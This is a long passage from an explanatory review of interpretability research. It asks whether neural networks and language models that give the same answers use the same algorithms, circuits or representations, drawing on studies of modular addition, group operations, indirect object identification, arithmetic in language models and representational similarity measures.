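- On division by 4, 8 leaves 0 and 6 leaves 2, so the answer leaves 2. It must be 2, 6 or 10.
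- Only 2 is on both lists.

A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar. A typical first-layer neuron receives the sum of two waves, one depending on a and the other on b. Suppose n is 66 and the frequency is 11. Each wave repeats exactly every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and 18, as if it were using remainders on division by 6. If n is 67, the wave repeats only approximately, with a value of 1 at 0 and 0.96 at 18. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset, and McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers to which a neuron responds almost identically.

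In outline, the abstract algorithm is:

1. Choose a small number of frequencies.
2. For each frequency, use neurons that raise the scores of an approximate coset containing the right answer.
3. Add up the scores and return the number with the highest total.

With frequencies f₁ to fₘ, a simple model of the total is

score(c) = cos(2πf₁(c − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(c − a − b)/n).

The right answer gets 1 from every frequency, so its total is 3 with Model A's frequencies of 3, 17 and 44. The number 20 places above the right answer gets 0.99 from frequency 3, so that frequency alone would barely separate the two. But it gets only 0.08 from frequency 17 and 0.86 from frequency 44, for a total of 1.94.

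McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

When n is 59, four frequencies are enough for an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum score (δ = 0.1). Six are enough when n is 590, and eight when n is 5,900. The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase adds about two. The ordinary theorem also splits a problem into at most about log n parts.

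The experiments support much of this. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock and Pizza transformers and networks without attention, with up to four layers, on many values of n. In all three designs, the number of frequencies learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. In many of the training settings, they could replace the neurons' inputs with the fitted waves without losing any accuracy. When n was 66, the networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies, which makes sense if they are approximating a method based on remainders. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned placement of the numbers use about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues can't explain the difference.

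This is consistent with what Zhong and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that different implementations can follow, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute its features. Both kinds of network fit the template because each circle adds a term containing cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score, and Pizza's extra factor changes only the size of that term. So the networks share an abstract algorithm, though their algorithms may differ when described in more detail.

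Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later went further, saying in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the two mechanisms "are not distinct". They tested this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), using a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. A Clock network should represent each sum as a single angle by the end of attention, so its activity at each frequency should trace a circle. In a Pizza network, the halfway points should fill a disc. They found the same disc in both networks.

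Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. In both the Clock and the Pizza designs, the two numbers were usually in nearly the same position on the neuron's circle. The difference between the two designs' patterns measured only 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for the least similar designs. They conclude that the pure Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

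The two groups disagree about the same stage of the same networks. The evidence from the released networks supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues. In the networks labelled Clock, attention seems to do only a little of the multiplication, and later layers do the rest. But when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetry using every combination of a, b and c, the two designs still differed substantially despite some overlap, with a score of 0.77 on the same kind of measure. The similarity of the first-layer patterns also doesn't account for the difference between Models A and B, whose scores depend on a − b to very different degrees.

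| What has to match | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 sums | same |
| Template: add up scores from a few frequencies | same |
| Shape of first-layer activity for one frequency | same in the released networks |
| How scores depend on a − b | different |

Which row matters depends on what we want to predict. The template is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need if n is ten times larger. To predict which sums a network will get wrong if we remove all but one of its circles, we need to know how its scores depend on a − b, because Model A, unlike Model B, fails at particular values of a − b.

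Even networks that match in all these respects can differ in ways that matter in practice. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition mod 31 using several methods. Every method that produced a general solution led to the same wave-based algorithm, and none led to Pizza. But standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while a modified method spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that they had hardly used before. The two groups' answers were not quite identical. On sums left out of training, the concentrated networks averaged 99.8% accuracy and the spread-out ones averaged 97.6%.

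### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock and Pizza began as explanations of different networks. A similar dispute concerned networks trained in the same way on the same task, which was to combine shuffles. Five objects can be put in 120 orders, so there are 120 possible shuffles. Doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network must name that shuffle when given the two. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this a group. The numbers on a clock face also form a group when combined by addition.

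Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. We can write a shuffle as a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s that records where each object goes, and multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call this way of turning a group into matrices a representation, which has nothing to do with a network's internal representations. In the proposed algorithm, the network:

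1. turns the shuffles a and b into matrices;
2. multiplies the matrices to get the one for the combined shuffle ab;
3. multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal to get the score for c.

For the 5 × 5 grids, this score is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. Many of the networks used a 4 × 4 version, in which each score is 1 lower. Clock is a special case of this algorithm in which the matrices are rotations.

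Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their account. In the network they studied most closely, scores predicted from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the real scores. They recovered the matrix for ab almost perfectly from the network's activity. Removing the activity corresponding to the 4 × 4 matrices made the network worse than random guessing, while removing the parts their account treats as noise did no harm.

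They also trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and found that the networks learned different representations. They called this weak universality because the networks shared a general method but not the representations it used. Nobody can yet predict which representations a network will learn, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still discover them only after training.

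*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced almost all of the results but found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where the matrices are single numbers. It concluded that most neurons check whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset. For example, the 24 shuffles that send object 3 to place 3 form a coset.

A neuron that checks for that coset receives two numbers. One stands for the place p where the first shuffle sends object 3. The other is minus the number that stands for q, the place whose object the second shuffle moves to place 3. If p and q are the same, the numbers cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. If they differ, the total is positive or negative, and a positive total makes the neuron fire, which rules the coset out. With five objects and five places there are 25 such checks, and together they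 identify the combined shuffle.

The two accounts are hard to separate because they predict almost the same scores. If a network checks cosets, the score for c should rise with the number of these cosets that contain both ab and c. Two shuffles share one of these cosets for each object they send to the same place, so this number equals the sum along the diagonal in the matrix account. High correlations between predicted and real scores therefore support both explanations equally. Stander and colleagues write that the evidence both teams found in the weights and scores "did not uniquely determine a single circuit".

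Stander and colleagues also altered 128 trained networks. In the coset account, a negative total is as good evidence as a positive one that the combined shuffle is outside the coset, but the network can't use it because its neurons turn negative totals into zero. The network should therefore improve if its neurons give the absolute value instead. When the researchers made that change without retraining, accuracy was perfect and the networks' remaining error shrank. Reversing the sign of the input from one shuffle, so that matching numbers no longer cancelled, reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both signs did no damage. The matrix account does not predict the improvement from absolute values.

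Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had missed part of the structure. The matrices do appear in the weights, but they act on a small set of learned vectors, and each matrix only rearranges them. In a network that learned shuffles of four objects, for example, the vectors were the corners of a tetrahedron. The shuffles that move one given corner to another form a coset, which is why each team found evidence for its own account. Roughly, the network lowers the score of any candidate answer that leaves a vector out of place, which the right answer never does.

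### Checking an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method developed by Jason Gross and others. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The simplest program ignores the explanation and runs the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, which gives the exact accuracy but is slow. A good explanation should allow a similar guarantee with less computation.

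The faster program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the lead is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must be right. Because the program checks the explanation against the real weights, a false explanation can only lead to a weak guarantee, such as "at least 0% accurate", and not to a false one.

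For shuffles of five objects, the unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, and the program ran three times as fast as the exhaustive check. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that the earlier explanations left out something important, although a cleverer proof might have produced a stronger guarantee from them.

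The other 55% of networks might use a different algorithm, or they might use the same one so untidily that the proof can't bound their errors. Their answers could be perfect in either case, and the exhaustive check could confirm that just as easily. When the proof succeeds, it shows that the explanation accounts for most of that network's correct answers. Success on two networks is much better evidence of a shared algorithm than their identical answers are. But that evidence only covers the algorithm as the explanation describes it, since the networks may use different sets of vectors.

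Later theoretical work supports the unified account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how networks could combine a series of operations and arrives at a construction with essentially the same structure. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. Their evidence so far is the clock-face results and the cosets that Stander and colleagues found for shuffles, and they have not tested the many groups in between.

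## Do language models that solve the same task use the same circuits?

The networks that learned clock arithmetic and shuffles are tiny, and each does only one task. A language model learns many tasks at once from ordinary text, so two language models have more room to develop different methods for the same task. How often they do matters because the third step of the argument from agreement to a shared algorithm assumes that a shared algorithm was not very unlikely to begin with. If separately trained models usually develop the same circuits, fairly modest agreement should convince us that two of them share an algorithm, but if they rarely do, we need much stronger evidence.

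Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about image-recognition networks. They had found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles in several networks of different designs, and in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal. Two networks can look more alike than they are, because a neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. Better evidence would be matching features in several layers of each network, connected by the same pattern of weights.

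Olah and colleagues suggested that if the hypothesis is true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one by one and hope they stop changing every year.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality from weak universality. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Their shuffle networks showed weak universality, meaning that they shared a general method but not its details.

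### Which name comes next?

Researchers have compared the circuit for indirect object identification across more language models than any other circuit. In this task, a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences.

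These answers fit more than one rule. A model could choose the name that appears only once, or it could use grammar to work out that John is the giver and so someone else must be the receiver. The two rules always agree on sentences of this form. They differ on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary waved and John gave a drink to", where both names appear twice, so only the grammar rule gives an answer, Mary.

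Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does something close to the first rule. The work happens mainly in its attention heads, units that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The circuit has three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
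3. Name mover heads copy the name that still gets their attention, which is "Mary".

To trace these steps, Wang and colleagues used an intervention called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change reach only a chosen later part of the network and measured how far Mary's lead over John fell. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. They also checked that the name mover heads copy names. When they fed a name through one of these heads, the same name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

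The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, some with surprising roles. Backup name mover heads take over the copying only if the researchers disable the regular ones. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the right name, which may help the model avoid overconfident mistakes. The account is incomplete because it leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, although the model can't do the task if all but the first are disabled. The circuit also failed the most demanding test that Wang and colleagues ran.

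### The same three steps in other models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same three steps in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. The main difference was in the heads that suppress names. GPT-2 medium has one important head of this kind, which lowers the score of John, the wrong name. It was the most important head for the task, as measured by path patching. In GPT-2 small, the suppressing heads make the model worse at the task.

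Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. They found the three steps in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each step, they measured the share of the total effect that came from the expected kinds of head. That share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that determine the output.

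Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Tigges and colleagues could also track how the circuit changed. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the algorithm's three steps stayed the same. A single model can therefore change its mechanism while keeping its algorithm, and it would be odd to expect two different models to match more closely than that.

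The Pythia circuits differ in some ways. The smallest has no duplicate token heads and relies on induction heads instead. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. Larger models also tend to spread the same role over more heads.

All these models learned entirely or mostly from English text. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a model of the same size and design that learned only from Chinese text. They had the test sentences translated and checked by native speakers. CPM preferred the right name to the wrong one in 84.5% of sentences, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small, but it used largely the same circuit. The exception was again in the heads that suppress names, where CPM has one that lowers the score of the repeated name.

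| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia | CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language of training text | English | English | English | Chinese |
| Detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Name that the suppressing heads push down | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats the two GPT-2 models as sharing one circuit and the Pythia models as sharing another, and its similarity test, Congruity, mostly separates the two families. But as the last row shows, GPT-2 medium is like Pythia in the one respect that Tigges and colleagues single out as distinguishing Pythia from GPT-2 small. The split between families may reflect some other difference, or the test may be measuring something besides the algorithm.

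The three steps match in all four columns, and they are the right level of description for someone who wants to know which rule these models follow. The last row matters more to someone who plans to disable the suppressing heads, because doing so makes GPT-2 small favour the right name more strongly and GPT-2 medium favour it less.

These models may have converged because the parts of this circuit are useful for more than names. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium a list of coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most, 25 also belonged to the circuit for names. The copying heads avoid the repeated word in the name task, but here they use the repeated word, "pencil", to find the colour to copy. Another task, choosing a later year than the one in the sentence, shared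 only 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit.

Ordinary text in any language contains a lot of repetition, so any model that learns to predict it benefits from parts that detect repeated words and copy earlier ones. These models are also all transformers, whose attention heads are well suited to copying. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a network without attention heads would solve the task the same way.

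### Where English and Chinese differ

Zhang and colleagues also examined single models that handle both languages. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, used many of the same heads to complete the sentences about names in English and in Chinese. Heads that were active more often on the English sentences also tended to be active more often on the Chinese ones, with a correlation of 0.72 across all heads. The correlation between the English name task and an unrelated English task was 0.48, which is a useful baseline because some heads are active whatever the model is doing.

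The unrelated task was to complete sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". The next word in English should be "walked", but Chinese verbs don't change form, so a model can repeat the verb. Zhang and colleagues compared how Qwen2-0.5B, another small multilingual model, does this in the two languages. The model used the same group of attention heads to copy the verb in both languages. A second group, which favours past-tense words, was active mainly in English.

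The feed-forward layers near the end of the network mattered only in English. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy at preferring the past tense to the present from 97% to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the correct verb was the model's top choice in 25% of sentences before the layers were disabled and 24% after. Because that share was low to begin with, the Chinese result is weaker evidence.

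This is roughly what we would expect if the task largely determines the circuit. The model uses the same parts for the steps that English and Chinese share, and has extra parts when English needs an extra step. But there are many ways to add a step, and a comparison within one model can't show whether another model would add it in the same place.

### Two accounts of how language models add

Unlike the name task, arithmetic has many obvious solutions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They concluded that all three models use a version of Clock, the algorithm that adds angles.

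According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The line records roughly how big the number is. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position of a number a on the circle with period T is given by

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

To add two numbers, a model adds their angles on each circle. For 27 + 38:

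| Circle repeats every | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers | 180° | 0° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 numbers | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 numbers | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 numbers | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | it is 65 or 165 |

The line can distinguish 65 from 165. On the last circle, which repeats every 100 numbers, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer. The other circles help because they space neighbouring numbers more widely. They are 36° apart on the circle for last digits, for example.

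Interventions support the claim that the models use the helix. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number with the point for the right number on the fitted helix. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the right number. A fit based on powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so a helix isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

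Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a very different conclusion about an overlapping set of models. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that individual neurons carry out, rather than a single procedure. One sample neuron strongly favours the outputs "5", "05" and "005". They labelled it with two heuristics, one for results that match a pattern of digits and one for results between 4 and 6. For 27 + 38, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers ending in 5 and another the scores of all answers in the sixties. Together they would give 65 the highest total, though neither could do the sum alone.

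The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. Suppose a neuron receives a wave that depends on the last digit of the sum s,

cos(2π(s − 5)/10),

and becomes active only when the wave is above 0.9. The wave is 1 when s ends in 5, but only 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds only to sums ending in 5. Someone who studied the neuron alone would call it a heuristic for the last digit, and someone who studied its input would see one of the circles on the helix. Both would be right.

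The Clock and heuristics accounts conflict over what happens between the inputs and the answer. On the Clock account, the model first builds a helix for a + b and then reads the answer from it. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute building the helix mainly to feed-forward layers 14 to 18 and reading it to layers 19 to 27. If the heuristics instead work directly from the two inputs, the model doesn't need this intermediate result. One could test this by rotating the helix's circle for last digits by 36° after layer 18. If the later layers read the answer from the helix, the last digit of every answer should go up by one.

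The evidence for a shared algorithm is also weaker than the evidence for a shared representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the individual components only in GPT-J. For the other two models, their evidence is that a helix for a + b fits the activity at the end of the sum, which they consider central to Clock. But a model that represents every number as a helix might represent its answer that way too, whatever method it used to calculate it. Networks can place numbers around circles and still combine them differently, as the dispute over Clock and Pizza showed.

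Llama3.1-8B got 98% of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%, so they must have given different answers to at least 17.5% of them. If both models use Clock, GPT-J carries it out much less accurately, and a test that compared only their outputs would have missed the similarity.

### Two models that read code

The studies so far each chose a task and looked for its circuit. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) instead compared two models on 58 basic constructs of Python and 57 of Rust. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which different Chinese companies trained to write code.

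One construct is the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction. Wilam took a varied set of prompts containing such a loop and recorded which neurons were active on all of them. He then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared in another role, such as in a comment. If 1,000 neurons were active for loops and 900 of them were also active for the word in other roles, "for" would score 100/1,000, or 0.1.

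The two models ranked the constructs similarly, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In other respects they differed.

| | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 |
| Layers with the highest scores | about 17 to 19 | 6 to 7 |
| Average score, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Average score, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| Response to six simple Python keywords such as "import" | early burst in layers 2 and 3 | almost nothing until layers 10 to 12, then a steady rise |

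Wilam concludes that the task determines what gets its own circuitry, while the model determines where that circuitry is and how it builds up through the layers. The scores peak about two thirds of the way through Qwen and a fifth of the way through DeepSeek, so the difference in location isn't only due to one network having more layers.

The similar rankings are weak evidence that the models use the same algorithms, though. Both models have relatively many dedicated neurons for the same constructs, but those neurons may process the constructs differently. Wilam notes that the scores depend heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. The word "for", for example, often appears in ordinary English comments, and this ambiguity in the language would affect any model.

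The differences also depend on how Wilam measured them. He counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.5, in both models and in every layer, so part of the contrast could come from one model having larger outputs in certain layers. When he used a method without this threshold on Qwen, he could tell a construct from the bare keyword with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The information is therefore present long before the layers where Qwen scores highest.

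Only some of the selected neurons passed a causal test. In Qwen, Wilam disabled the neurons selected for each of seven Python constructs and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of random neurons. The neurons for four constructs clearly passed, those for two were marginal, and those for "break" failed. He did not run the test on DeepSeek, so the comparison between the models is based on correlations.

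In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and Joshi (2026) looked for the circuit behind code models' common habit of writing Python when the user hasn't named a language. When they allowed the search to keep at most 12 components, it found a circuit that beat random sets of the same size in 1 of 15 settings. When they allowed 40, it found one in 6 of 15. Research teams that used different limits could therefore easily disagree about whether the same two models share a circuit.

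### When a finding carries over

Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of some model keep track of which adjectives belong to which noun. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what this should lead us to expect of a different model. We shouldn't expect heads 1 and 2 to do the same job there, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Any claim that carries over has to be more general, and Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models might correspond:

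- **Function:** disabling them has similar effects on behaviour.
- **Development:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Position:** they are in similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the network's depth.
- **Relations:** their parts connect to one another, and to the rest of the network, in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** their weights are similar in some deeper sense that researchers don't yet understand well.

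Trott considers function the most important. A match in one respect doesn't guarantee a match in another. The name circuits in GPT-2 medium and CPM have similar functions and connections, although the models learned different languages. The two code models, Qwen and DeepSeek, favour the same constructs but process them at very different depths, so a researcher couldn't find the relevant layer in DeepSeek by looking where it is in Qwen.

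Trott tried the scheme on one of the simplest known parts of a transformer, a head that attends to the token just before the current one. He tracked such heads in four sizes of Pythia, each trained nine times from different random starting points. Within each size, the heads appeared at almost the same stage of training every time. The timing was also similar across sizes, though larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and faster. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not disable them, so he did not test what the models use them for.

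These results support a cautious form of weak universality. For a few simple tasks, transformers trained on ordinary text often learn the same main steps, while the particular heads, layers and secondary parts vary. But researchers chose tasks that may have unusually few workable solutions. Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification partly because an understandable algorithm exists for it, and Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models can do. Tigges and colleagues warn that models may be less similar on harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms.

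Most of the models are also small or old. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same model and task, partly so that it can compare its results with earlier work on the circuit. The largest models in these comparisons have about 8 billion weights. Larger models take more computation to study, which led Tigges and colleagues to leave the two largest Pythia models out of their search for circuits. The companies that make the strongest models do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot trace circuits in them.

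## Do similar internal representations mean similar reasoning?

Comparing representations is much quicker than tracing a circuit, which takes a lot of work and covers only one task. Researchers run the same inputs through two models, record the activity at some layer of each as vectors, and calculate how similar the two sets of vectors are. They need access to the models' weights but don't need to know how either model works, so they can compare dozens of models at once.

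Such comparisons can connect agreement with reasoning only if models that give the same answers have similar representations and models with similar representations process them in similar ways. Neither condition holds in general, even for very simple networks.

### One function, many representations

Consider a network with two layers that only multiply and add. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any matrix G that has an inverse,

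W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

We can therefore replace the first layer with GW₁, which changes the hidden representations, and the second with W₂G⁻¹, which undoes the change. The output stays the same for every input.

Suppose a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), which are at right angles. Let G turn any vector (a, b) into (a + b, 0.1b). The new network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "car" as (1, 0.1), which point in almost the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.995). Its second layer can still recover the original vectors exactly, and the two networks give identical answers. But from the hidden vectors alone, we might conclude that only the first network distinguishes clearly between cats and cars.

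In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every way that such a network can solve a given task. For the task of placing items in a hierarchy of categories, they found weights that solve it perfectly while the hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar functions, because two networks can have the same first layer and different second layers.

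Representations can vary much less when a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, because the training data then completely determine how similar each pair of hidden vectors is. Networks that tolerate small errors in their weights are limited in much the same way. In the example of the cat and the car, the new second layer multiplies by ten, so an error of 0.01 in a hidden vector becomes an error of 0.1 in the output. Tolerating noise in the inputs or doing well on new data does not limit the representations like this. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of more realistic networks. Trained networks may therefore have similar representations partly because training favoured small or robust weights.

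The cat and car networks arguably use the same algorithm, even though their representations look different. Their hidden states correspond one to one, with the same steps between them, as Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires. So dissimilar representations don't show that two networks use different algorithms.

### When equal outputs do constrain representations

Language models have less freedom in their last step. A typical model ends with a vector f(x) for the text so far, and has a vector g(y) for each token y that could come next. It scores each token by the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

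p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / sum of exp(f(x)·g(z)) over all tokens z.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about models of this kind. Suppose two models give every token the same probability after every text. Then, under one condition, a single invertible matrix A turns the final vectors of one into those of the other, so that f′(x) = Af(x) for every text x. The proof is short:

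1. Take two tokens, such as "tea" and "coffee", and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the result is f(x)·(g(tea) − g(coffee)).
2. The two models give the same probabilities, so this number is the same in both.
3. If the final vectors contain M numbers, M suitable pairs of tokens give M equations. Solving them gives the matrix A, which is the same for every text.

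The condition, called diversity, is that there are pairs of tokens whose vector differences point in M independent directions. Suppose M is 2 and all the token vectors lie on one horizontal line. The vertical part of f(x) then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it could take any value without changing the probabilities. Meeting the condition takes at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 easily has that many, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each vector. The theorem requires both models to have the same tokens and the same M, but their architectures can differ.

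As the first step of the proof shows, the final vector is little more than another way of writing down the probabilities. Two models could add numbers by different algorithms, and their final vectors would still match in the way the theorem describes if their probabilities did. Similarity at the last layer is therefore no evidence of a shared algorithm beyond what the matching probabilities already provide. Nobody has yet proved a comparable theorem for the earlier layers, where the algorithms would differ.

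Separately trained models also never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal probabilities are enough. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical:

KL = sum of p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] over all y.

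They proved that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like without any linear map relating their final vectors. This is possible because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs. Suppose two image classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 99.8%. One gives "automobile" 0.15% and "horse" 0.05%, and the other swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.001. But the first classifier rates "automobile" three times as likely as "horse", while the second rates it a third as likely, and the proof depends on ratios like these.

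Nielsen and colleagues also constructed pairs of models to show the effect. As they lengthened the vectors for the labels, both models became more certain of the same answers, and the KL divergence between them fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

They found something similar in trained networks. In one small image classifier, the vectors for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships. When they trained it again, the vectors for trucks lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two versions did equally well on new pictures, but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between their probabilities was about 1.1, so this pair shows that equally good networks can have dissimilar representations, but not that networks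 with nearly equal probabilities can. In another experiment, wider networks had probabilities closer to each other's and more similar representations, so large models may differ less.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) proves that if two models' scores for all tokens are close enough, their final vectors are approximately linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence, which is a less strict measure of closeness, also limits how far apart the scores can be, but the limit includes the factor 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any token. If τ is one in a million, the factor is about 760 million, which makes the guarantee from KL divergence useless in practice.

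This matters for distillation, which usually trains the student to minimise KL divergence from its teacher. In the 2026 experiments, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a simple linear test could detect in the teacher's vectors. Students trained to match the teacher's scores preserved those concepts better.

Most studies of agreement compare only each model's top answer, not the probabilities. One model might give "Canberra" a probability of 40% and another 99.9%, and they would count as agreeing as long as it was the top answer for both. Neither the original theorem nor the later guarantee applies to models that merely choose the same answers.

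### What a similarity score measures

To compare earlier layers, researchers have to measure similarity directly. The most common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another:

1. Run n inputs through both networks, and subtract each network's average vector from its vectors. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input.
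2. For each network, calculate the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives a table showing how similar each input is to every other.
3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The result is equal to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

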